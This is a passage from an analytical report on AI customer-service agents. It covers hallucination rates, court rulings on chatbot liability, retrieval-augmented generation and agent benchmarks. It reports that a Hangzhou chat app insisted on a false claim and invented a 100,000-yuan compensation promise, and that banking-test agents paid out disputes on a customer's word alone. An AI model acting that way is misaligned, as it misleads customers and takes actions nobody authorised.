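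The 79% accuracy does not apply to the retailer's private facts, because it was measured on questions from sources that a model could have learned from. If the returns policy for electronics never appeared in training, accuracy on it is close to zero apart from lucky guesses, and nearly every question falls in the denominator of the hallucination rate. That conditional rate overstates Fable 5.2's problem on public facts, but it is the relevant figure for private ones. If it carried over unchanged, a raw agent built on Fable 5.2 would invent an answer to about 57 of every 100 questions about unpublished policies, and one built on Gemini 4 Carbon to about 4.

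The measured rate of false statements probably won't be the same for questions about a particular shop. A model may be better at detecting that it has no access to a shop's internal rules than that it can't recall a point of tax law, which would lower the rate. But an easily guessed return period or a famous shop's name could raise it. The results here don't show which effect is larger.

Still, the gap between 57% and 4% counts against the strongest versions of premise 3. Vendors who say that no better model will help are right about missing knowledge, but their case is weaker for made-up answers. Google appears to have cut guessing on hard questions to a small fraction of its former level by changing the model, without using company documents.

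A better model can't answer the customer. At a 4% rate, it would still leave about 96 of those 100 policy questions for the shop's staff.

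## Who answers for what the agent says

Premise 2 of the case against raw deployment is that customers act on what the model tells them and the company bears the cost. Courts in Canada, Germany, China and the United States have ruled on false statements by chatbots. They ruled against the companies that used a chatbot to deal with customers on their own website, while companies that offered a general AI service to the public had mixed results.

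### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The most frequently cited ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

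The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the same website. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return flight five days later, then applied for the lower fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

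The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page.
3. It made the statement negligently. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
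4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no way of knowing that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. The reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chat. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a suitable term could have protected it.

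Rivers awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. (By the decision's own figures, that difference is C$670.88. The tribunal made two addition errors of C$10 each, both at Moffatt's expense.)

Nothing in the decision shows that the chatbot used a language model, so the case isn't evidence that language models make false statements, although people often cite it as an example of hallucination. Rivers noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the exchange took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law firm McMillan suggests in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have been rule-based, giving scripted replies to keywords. If so, someone probably wrote the script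 wrongly or forgot to update it. The case is still good evidence about who pays for a false automated statement.

### A clinic and its specialists

In a German case, the court did treat the chatbot as AI. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, over its chatbot's answers. Aesthetify's two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The Higher Regional Court of Hamm issued its judgment after a hearing on 12 May 2026, and the association has published it.

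In April 2025, a user asked the chatbot whether the two men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. When the user asked which specialist title they held, it said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the second title doesn't exist in Germany.

Aesthetify told the court that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's web pages and FAQs, stored in a searchable database, so by its account this was not a raw deployment. The association did not concede this, but both sides agreed that the company's texts contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the clinic as specialists, so the model may have attached their titles to the directors, but the court did not determine the cause.

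The court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own conduct. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on the answers. The judges replied that Aesthetify ran the chatbot and set the limits it worked within. They compared it with a program that assembles contracts from users' entries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed that program's output to the company behind it.

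Aesthetify also argued that users know AI makes mistakes. The court rejected this too, finding that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot to communicate with customers if they distrusted such answers.

The judges then concluded that the company would lose even if it were right that it was liable only for failing to take precautions. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful business should have expected the question and the risk of a hallucinated answer. Aesthetify could also easily have taken, before launch, the two precautions it took after the association complained. It had the chatbot instructed to answer such questions neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist.

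The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. Each culpable breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The association did not have to show that any patient had lost money, and no patient received any money. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

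### A promise of 100,000 yuan

A court in China reached the opposite result. The defendant ran a general-purpose chat app based on its own language model. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (浙江法治报, 2026), a Chinese legal newspaper's report on what it calls the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination, gives the court's reasoning in detail.

In June 2025, a user asked the app about a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated the claim. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, it then generated the sentence "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied the university's own admissions information. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed.

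The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't make a binding declaration or act as anyone's agent.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions.
- Neither ordinary social expectations nor business custom gave the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- There was no evidence that the company had ever indicated that it would be bound by the model's output.

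The first reason would apply equally to a retailer's agent, but the second and third would be harder for the retailer to use. A retailer deploys an agent partly to tell customers its terms, and a customer has much better reason to believe a retailer's agent about a 30-day return than a general chatbot about a payout of 100,000 yuan. The Hangzhou ruling therefore gives a retailer little assurance that it can disown its agent's promises.

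The court also held that the user had to prove the company was at fault, because the app was a service and the strict rules for defective products did not apply. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no single intended use against which to test its quality, and that the text it generates is not usually dangerous in itself. The court added that the provider can't sufficiently foresee or control what the model will generate, and that liability without fault might hold back the industry.

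Fault then depended on three duties. The provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must also warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and warn them immediately in particular situations where they have a lot at stake. Finally, it must use technical measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate, and the court named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as an example. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case in the same newspaper, calls the first a duty to achieve a result and the third a duty to make reasonable efforts, so a false answer alone doesn't prove fault.

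The court found that the company had taken reasonable care by using RAG and putting warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also found that the user had offered no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or run up extra costs, and that the false information had not materially affected his decisions about applying. The claim would have failed for lack of harm even if the company had taken no care, so the ruling is weaker support for RAG as a legal defence than it first appears.

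### Claims against OpenAI and Google

Warnings also helped the provider in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely claimed that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken ChatGPT's output as stating "actual facts". *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge considered the warnings that came with the program. She also found that Walters, as a public figure, could not show actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

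A shop that misstates its own returns policy isn't defaming anyone, so the requirement of actual malice would not help it. The argument about warnings could help, but it is weaker for a shop. The journalist was a professional using a general tool on a document about someone else's lawsuit, whereas a customer who asks a shop about its own rules has already gone to the obvious authority.

Google had less success with a similar argument. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on the AI-generated overviews Google shows above its search results. A search for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began by confirming the suspicion and linked the publisher to unrelated companies. None of the web pages Google listed made that connection, and the first one didn't mention the publisher.

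The court held that the overview was Google's own statement and that Google was directly liable for it, regardless of fault. Google argued that users could check the links and knew that they should. The judges replied that a person who makes a statement is not excused just because others can disprove it. They also thought that Google could check its overviews, at least by comparing them with the pages they draw on. The ruling was a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance. The publisher had complained to Google before going to court, and the judges left open whether Google would have had a duty to check without a complaint.

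| Defendant | Role | Claim | Did fault matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Used a chatbot for its own customers | Compensation | Yes | Paid C$812.02 |
| Aesthetify | Used a chatbot for its own customers | Order to stop | No | Lost, appeal allowed |
| Chat app in Hangzhou | Provided a general chatbot | Compensation | Yes | Won |
| OpenAI | Provided a general chatbot | Compensation | Yes | Won |
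| Google | Provided AI answers in its search engine | Order to stop | No | Mostly lost |

Part of the pattern comes from what the claimants wanted, since they had to show fault to get compensation but not to have a German court stop a false statement. The defendant's role also matters. The Hangzhou court excused the provider partly because nobody can foresee everything people will ask a general chatbot, whereas a retailer can foresee most of its customers' questions and knows or can find the right answers.

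A company that deploys an agent probably can't shift its responsibility to customers onto the firm that made the model. The Hamm court held Aesthetify answerable for its contractor's work, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) warns companies not to count on blaming a developer or vendor. The company may still be able to recover its losses from the vendor, depending on their contract.

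### New rules and insurance

The law firm DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026, but legislators and regulators there have begun to rule out the defence that Air Canada tried. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still present evidence about whether they could have foreseen the harm.

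New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection went further on 20 October 2026, when it proposed rules for automated customer service systems, including phone menus as well as AI agents. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that a business would have to make clear at the start that the customer isn't dealing with a human representative. Anysphere's support bot "Sam" would not have met this requirement.

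The proposal also covers false answers. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that automated systems would have to avoid repeatedly sending customers to unhelpful menus or responding with irrelevant or incorrect information. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that the proposal would prohibit promising help and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" doing these things. On that reading, one wrong answer about headphones would probably not be a violation, but giving every customer the wrong return period might be.

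Under another clause, which may matter more for isolated errors, relying on a technology is no defence to a violation of any law or rule that the department enforces. The department and two other city agencies had already said in a joint statement in September that a business can't escape responsibility for a deceptive statement "because it was generated by a chatbot". Violators of the new rules would owe restitution to the customers they harmed, as well as fines of $525 for a first violation and up to $3,500 for repeated ones.

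Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations were resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many came from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would help identify some of the false answers recorded as resolutions in the first.

PYMNTS lists insurers among those making businesses pay for invented answers. A policy's wording determines whether it covers an agent's false statements, so a company should check before launch whether its liability insurance excludes losses caused by AI.

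### Whether grounding and testing count as reasonable care

In a claim for compensation, evidence of care can help the defendant. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, and the airline's main answer was that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website. The Hangzhou provider could point to its warnings and its use of RAG. The lawyer Ivy Liang advises AI providers to keep records they could use in court, such as incident logs and dated versions of the warnings users saw. The same advice suits a retailer, which could also keep its test questions and the agent's answers.

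Grounding alone is unlikely to be enough. Aesthetify said it had given its chatbot accurate documents, but the Hamm court still thought the company should have prevented the error before launch. Aesthetify seems not to have tested the chatbot with the obvious question. The retailer could foresee "Can I return headphones after 20 days?" at least as easily. A company that has never asked its agent such a question would struggle to show that it had been careful, however good its documents are.

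Linking to sources doesn't shift responsibility to the customer. Air Canada and Google both made that argument, and it failed. The effect of general warnings is less clear. They helped OpenAI and the Hangzhou provider, but Aesthetify failed with the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. McMillan recommends disclaimers but notes that they may not fully protect a company.

This care would not have protected Aesthetify from liability on the court's main ground, which required no fault. DLA Piper concludes from the Canadian and German cases that courts may be moving towards "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. This describes the German judgment well but slightly overstates *Moffatt*, where negligence was one of the five elements, although the tribunal needed little evidence of it beyond the contradiction between the chatbot and the webpage.

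The second half of premise 2 is therefore fairly well supported for companies that deploy agents, though by only two decisions, one from a small-claims tribunal and the other open to appeal. But under the approach in *Moffatt*, the company is liable only if the customer lost something by relying on the false answer. If the customer with the headphones asks on day 20, she has already missed the 14-day limit, so when the agent wrongly tells her that she has 30 days, she may lose only the postage for a return that the shop refuses. If she asks on day 10, gets the same answer and waits until day 20, the answer costs her the whole refund.

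Few customers will go to a tribunal over a pair of headphones. If a customer doesn't, she bears the direct loss, and the company loses money only if it refunds her voluntarily or she stops buying from it.

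## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

Aesthetify says its chatbot drew only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, but it still invented specialist titles. Premise 4 of the case against raw deployment is that grounding and curation will make such inventions rare enough. Most companies ground their agents with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the customer's question and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe this as moving from a closed-book to an open-book setting.

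### From a returns page to an answer

Suppose the retailer has 400 help pages. Before any customer writes in, software splits the pages into passages, usually called chunks, so that it can later retrieve only the relevant ones. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) split 2,642 pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft into 11,612 chunks of about 1,500 characters each. Splitting by length is simple, but it can separate a rule from its exceptions. If the returns page opens with the 30-day rule and gives the exception for electronics six paragraphs later, the two may end up in different chunks, leaving the rule without any mention of the exception.

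When the customer asks whether she can return the headphones she bought 20 days ago, the software searches the chunks. Keyword search ranks them by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. It finds every product page that mentions headphones, but it may miss the line "Electronics: 14 days" because that line shares no distinctive word with her question.

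Embedding search compares meanings. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity between a question vector q and a chunk vector d is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

(q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Similarity search can connect headphones with electronics, but it can also rank a chunk about repairing headphones highly when the question is about returning them. Some chunk is always the nearest, so a system that takes the top five will retrieve five chunks even if the retailer has never written anything about returns.

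Many systems run both searches and merge the two lists. In a common method called reciprocal rank fusion, each list gives a chunk 1/(60 + rank) points. Suppose the exception for electronics comes 8th in the keyword list and 2nd in the embedding list, while a headphone product page comes 1st and 12th:

exception: 1/68 + 1/62 ≈ 0.0308

product page: 1/61 + 1/72 ≈ 0.0303

The exception does slightly better. Some systems then add reranking, in which another model reads the question alongside each of the top-ranked chunks and reorders the chunks.

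The harness pastes the top few chunks into the prompt, each with a label, and adds an instruction such as "Answer only from these passages and cite the one you used". The passages make a correct answer much more likely, but nothing forces the model to follow them, and it generates the citation the same way as the rest of the text.

For 700 questions that the wiki could answer, Thakur and colleagues' search put the right chunk among the top five 91% of the time. The 27 models they tested averaged 68.5% accuracy, up from 24.3% without retrieval. Missing chunks can therefore explain at most 9 points of the 31.5-point shortfall. The models lost the rest, at least 22 points, on questions for which they had the right passage.

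### Other ways to supply the facts

The agent needs a live lookup to find out when this customer bought her headphones, because no help page records the date. A live lookup is a tool call that fetches her order from the retailer's database. Lookups suit facts that differ between customers or change by the hour, such as delivery status and stock. They return an exact record instead of a similar-looking passage, but the agent can still request the wrong order or misread a field. The headphones question needs both a lookup and a document, because the purchase date is in the database and the 14-day limit is on a help page.

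An agent can also search the documents itself, much as coding agents search a programmer's files. It runs commands that list files, look for a word or open a page. If a search for "headphones returns" finds nothing useful, it can try "electronics". If it opens the whole returns page, it will see the exception below the general rule. This takes more steps, so the customer waits longer.

The simplest method is to put every document in the prompt. A shop with ten short pages could reasonably do this without search. With 400 pages of 300 tokens each, the harness would have to send 120,000 tokens at every turn, and the model would have to pick out the two relevant lines from them.

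### When the passages don't contain the answer

Search can fail, and sometimes nobody has written the answer down. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that a question has sufficient context if and only if the supplied text supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true.

Under this definition, a check for sufficient context would pass the retailer's outdated page that gives 30 days for electronics. It would arguably also pass the general returns page without the exception, because "Yes, you have 30 days" is a plausible answer based on that page. But if the general page said that some products have shorter limits, the context would be visibly incomplete, and the agent would have a reason to search again.

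Models often answer even when the context is insufficient, as Joren and colleagues found in the leading models of 2024. They also found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. The researchers suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

Thakur and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect, in which retrieval made models more likely to acknowledge that they lacked an answer. They wrote 300 questions about things that appeared on the wiki only after 31 March 2025, and let the models search only a copy from before that date. When asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer of 8 without retrieval (the correct answer is 4) but abstained with it. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, retrieval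 raised the share of questions on which models acknowledged lacking the answer from 17.1% to 56.4%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions among all questions, including those that retrieval had made answerable, so some of the drop in abstentions is the intended effect of retrieval. The Minecraft figures cover only questions that the wiki copy couldn't answer, so they are better evidence about guessing. They suggest that retrieval helps a good deal but leaves a large problem, since the models failed to acknowledge that the answer was missing about 44% of the time.

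Some of those failures were invented answers, and others were what Thakur and colleagues call premise denials. Qwen3 32B, for example, answered that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. A shop's agent could likewise tell a customer that a product that went on sale yesterday doesn't exist.

More searching made models worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. When models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, the share of correct abstentions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Supplying ten chunks instead of five also reduced abstention, as did rewriting the query and reranking the results. In one case, gpt-oss-120b correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it answered using a passage about Magma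 Cubes. The prompt for the extra rounds asked the model whether it had enough context to answer, which may have encouraged it to answer. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the additional text.

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on 491 real queries from the logs of company RAG systems, which are closer to help-desk work than Minecraft is, and reports worse results. In 227 test cases, the retrieved passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 13 models, declined to answer in 42.7% of these cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6%. In another 309 cases, the passages contradicted each other, as the retailer's old and new returns pages might. The best model here, DeepSeek-R1, recognized the conflict in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 18.5%.

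Some prompts in that test had explicit rules for handling gaps and conflicts. All 13 models recognized conflicts more often with such rules, but only two declined significantly more often when the answer was missing. The researchers did not assign the rules at random, so other differences between the cases may have contributed. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) found that models given only irrelevant text produced false answers more than half the time, and that adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help. Telling an agent to admit when it can't find the answer may help less than a company hopes.

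The type of search seems to matter too. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three collections. An agent that combined keyword and embedding search refused 76.7% of the questions and gave unsupported wrong answers to 12.8%. An agent that searched for required words refused 82.8% and gave unsupported wrong answers to 8.3%. According to the paper, repeated failure to find an exact term signals that the information may be absent, whereas the combined search keeps returning related passages.

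*Beyond Top-K* (2026) offers similar evidence from a tiny sample. Its test included five questions whose answers weren't in the document. The system with embedding search answered four of them, and the one with plain text search answered none. The paper also sorts the test's failures on 51 questions by cause. With embedding search, the evidence never reached the model in 13 cases, the model declined an answerable question in 11, and it gave an ungrounded answer in 14. Better search would have addressed only some of these failures.

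### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first to pay for products built on RAG. In early 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero". That spring, Magesh and colleagues tested the tool and two others on more than 200 legal questions and graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement.

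LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, and the Westlaw tool on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, which left it fewer chances to be wrong. When it and the Westlaw tool answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

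Many of the errors came with real citations. The Westlaw tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision that had struck the law down. These errors are harder to spot than a made-up case because the link works and leads to a relevant document. A customer who sees a link to the returns page under "Yes, you have 60 days" may not click it to check.

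LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) rightly warns that the study covered older versions of these products. In a newer test, reported in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four models with either keyword or embedding search and asked the resulting eight systems 317 questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%.

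GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest hallucination rate on the civil code (8.3%) and tied for the lowest on the GDPR (20.1%). Only about 1.5% of its claims on the GDPR were unsupported, but it averaged 18 claims per answer.

Neither search method was consistently better. Switching from keyword to embedding search raised GPT-5's rate on the GDPR from 20.1% to 36.2% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate on the civil code from 45.8% to 32.1%. Das and colleagues also report a stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts. For several systems this count is higher than the ordinary one, which can't happen if both use the same labels, so the strict figures are hard to interpret.

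In a separate set of 142 questions written by legal experts, those with a false premise produced especially high hallucination rates. Similarly, a retail customer might ask, "How do I use my 60-day return period?", and an agent can give a helpful-sounding but wrong answer without checking whether that period exists.

Das and colleagues didn't run the models without retrieval, so their figures show how much hallucination remained, not how much retrieval removed. Evidence of how much it removes comes from comparisons such as those by Magesh and by Thakur, and from Pysklo and colleagues' office tasks. All of them found a real reduction, but hallucination never fell close to zero. None of them tested the leading models of late 2026.

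### A simulated bank with 698 documents

A business agent also has to act on what it reads. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called τ-Banking, which simulates the support desk of a fictional bank with 698 documents, or about 195,000 tokens. The test comes from the research group at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

In each of the 97 tasks, the agent talks with a customer played by another model. In one, a customer wants to close her credit card because of the annual fee. The bank's procedure tells the agent to check for open disputes, replacement cards on order, the age of the account and any unpaid balance. The agent finds that she owes $75 and, with her consent, pays it from her checking account. It must then check whether the bank has recently tried to persuade her to stay, record her reason for leaving and, because she has had the card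 for more than two years, offer to waive the fee for a year. She doesn't know about the waiver and is instructed not to ask for it.

The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent can't see 51 of the tools at the start and has to find their names in the documents before using them. At the end, software checks whether the bank's database is in the correct state. If the agent skipped the waiver, the whole task counts as a failure.

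The researchers varied how the agent got its information. These are the best results for a single attempt at each task:

| What the agent had | Success | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2.3% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| All documents in the prompt | 11.9% | GPT-5.2 |
| Keyword search | 24.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| Embedding search | 24.7% | GPT-5.2 |
| File search | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| Only the documents the task required | 39.7% | Claude Opus 4.5 |

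The first row is about as close to raw deployment as this test gets, although these agents did have tools and a general policy. Even the 2% in that row overstates their ability, because two of the 97 tasks only check that an agent doesn't hallucinate when information is absent. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of its 388 runs, or 0.8%. It attempted each task four times, so 8 of those runs were on these two tasks, and it failed at least 5 of them.

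Putting everything in the prompt worked less than half as well as searching. (This excludes Claude Opus 4.5, whose context window was too small.) The last row matters more for premise 4 because the best model still failed six tasks in ten even when the researchers did the retrieval perfectly.

The share of required documents that an agent found was also a poor predictor of how many tasks it completed. With the same embedding search, Claude Opus 4.5 found 58% of the required documents and completed 19.6% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 found 45% and completed 24.7%. Neither adding a reranker nor retrieving 20 documents at a time instead of 10 made a significant difference to success.

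File search was the best method on average, at 19.2% compared with about 17% for the others, but it could be very slow. GPT-5.2 took 26 minutes per task with it, while Claude Opus 4.5 took three minutes and did almost as well.

These scores are already out of date. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best score had doubled in nine months, though Artificial Analysis runs the test itself and its version may differ from the one in the March paper. The new top score is also well above the 39.7% that the best model reached in March when it was given the right documents. If the tasks are comparable, better search can't fully explain the gain, and the newer models must also be better at applying what they find. This supports the view that better general models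 matter even for grounded agents, although the leading model still fails almost half the tasks.

### Success on every attempt

A bank needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Shi and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k independent attempts. If task i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt and there are n tasks, then

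pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ) / n

GPT-5.2 with one of the embedding searches had a pass^1 of 24.7% and a pass^4 of 13.4%. That is a steep fall, but it would have been far steeper if every task had been equally hard. An agent with a 24.7% chance at each task, and independent attempts, would get all four right only

0.247⁴ ≈ 0.4%

of the time. At the other extreme, an agent that always completed the same quarter of the tasks and never any others would have a pass^4 of about 25%, the same as its pass^1.

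The published values for one to four attempts are enough to work out how GPT-5.2's successes were distributed, assuming four attempts at each task:

| Successes in four attempts | Tasks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks expected if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 | 41 |
| 0 | 57 | 31 |

The agent could do 13 tasks dependably and never completed 57 others. Most of its failures came from something about the task rather than chance, so a company can look for the kinds of request its agent handles well and send the rest to staff.

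A single successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. GPT-5.2 completed 40 of the tasks at least once, but it also failed 27 of those 40 at least once. Reliability also varied between models with similar averages. With the required documents supplied, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a single attempt (36.3% against 33.8%), but both succeeded on all four attempts for 19.6% of tasks.

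### Why the banking agents failed

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and then grouped the explanations. They describe four groups, which together cover a little under half of the failures:

| Problem | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient search and unwarranted assumptions | about 23% | A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards. |
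| Products that affect one another | about 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a bonus rate, although another account pays more without one. |
| Steps in the wrong order | about 5% | The agent files a dispute first, which blocks the credit limit increase that the customer also wants. |
| Trusting the customer | about 4% | A customer says the bank has approved all her disputes, and the agent pays out without checking. |

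Few of these failures are hallucinations in the narrower sense. The agent that files the dispute too early may have said nothing false. The agent that considers only credit cards has probably told the customer something untrue about the highest bonus, but because it searched too narrowly. A failure rate of 75% in this test therefore doesn't mean the agent misinformed 75% of customers, and the test doesn't report how many it did.

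For the retailer, the assumptions are the most worrying group. A customer who writes "Can I return these?" might mean headphones, a gift or something from a clearance sale, and each may have its own return rule. Retrieval can't settle which one she means, so the agent has to ask.

### How one wrong passage spreads

Suppose the retailer also has shops in another country, where customers can return electronics within 28 days. The agent searches for "return electronics" and the foreign page comes up first. The agent reads the limit as 28 days, looks up the order and correctly calculates that 20 days have passed. It concludes that the return is allowed, issues the refund and tells the customer that she was within the 28-day limit. Its only mistake was relying on the foreign page, and each later step followed correctly from the one before.

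Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, calls this a cascading hallucination. The process has five stages: forming the query, retrieving, reasoning, using tools and writing the answer. Because each stage is consistent with the last, a check that compares the reply with the retrieved passages finds nothing wrong. Asking the model to review its own answer has the same weakness, and caught 12.8% of cascades in Mishra's experiments with GPT-4o.

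Mishra planted most of the errors in those experiments, so the percentage is weak evidence about ordinary use. In a small pilot with 50 wrong answers that had no planted errors, Mishra's detector flagged 38, and manual inspection found the pattern of a cascade in 34. This suggests that cascades are common among failures of this kind, although the questions were general-knowledge puzzles that require several searches, which gives early mistakes more chances to affect later steps.

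An agent that writes its own queries can make the problem worse. After reading the foreign page, it may search for "28-day returns", which will find more pages from the same country. The agent will then have several sources that give the same wrong limit.

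## Curating the company's knowledge and adapting the model

The retailer's agent refunded headphones under another country's 28-day rule because its search ranked the wrong page first. Labelling every returns page with the country it covers could have prevented this. This labelling is part of domain curation, which means maintaining the material an agent uses in one field.

Curation differs from training a specialised model, which changes the model's parameters but not the documents. Vendors such as AI21 sometimes go from saying a company needs its own data to saying it needs a specialised model, but evidence that it needs the data doesn't establish that it needs the model.

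### One old page

Suppose again that the retailer cut its limit for electronics from 30 days to 14, on 1 March. This time an employee edited the returns page, but an old FAQ about gifts still gives 30 days for everything. A customer asks about headphones she bought 20 days ago, the search finds the FAQ, and the agent answers yes. Curation would deal with the FAQ in five steps:

1. Choose the authoritative document. The retailer decides that the returns page settles all questions about returns, and makes one employee responsible for it.
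2. Resolve contradictions. That employee compares other pages with the returns page and finds the FAQ.
3. Date and retire old material. The employee removes the line from the FAQ, or marks when it stopped applying.
4. Write down unwritten rules. Staff may routinely accept late returns of faulty headphones, although no page mentions it.
5. Build test questions from real requests. The employee collects customers' emails, records the right answer to each, and runs them through the agent after every edit.

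The third step is hard because the old limit may still apply to some customers. A customer who bought headphones on 25 February and writes on 17 March is also on day 20, and the retailer may want to honour the limit that applied when she paid. In that case, deleting every trace of the 30-day rule would lead the agent to wrongly refuse her return. The returns page should give both limits and the purchase dates they cover. The test set should include a question about a purchase before 1 March and one about a purchase after it, along with vague requests and questions that no page answers.

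### What outdated pages do to answers

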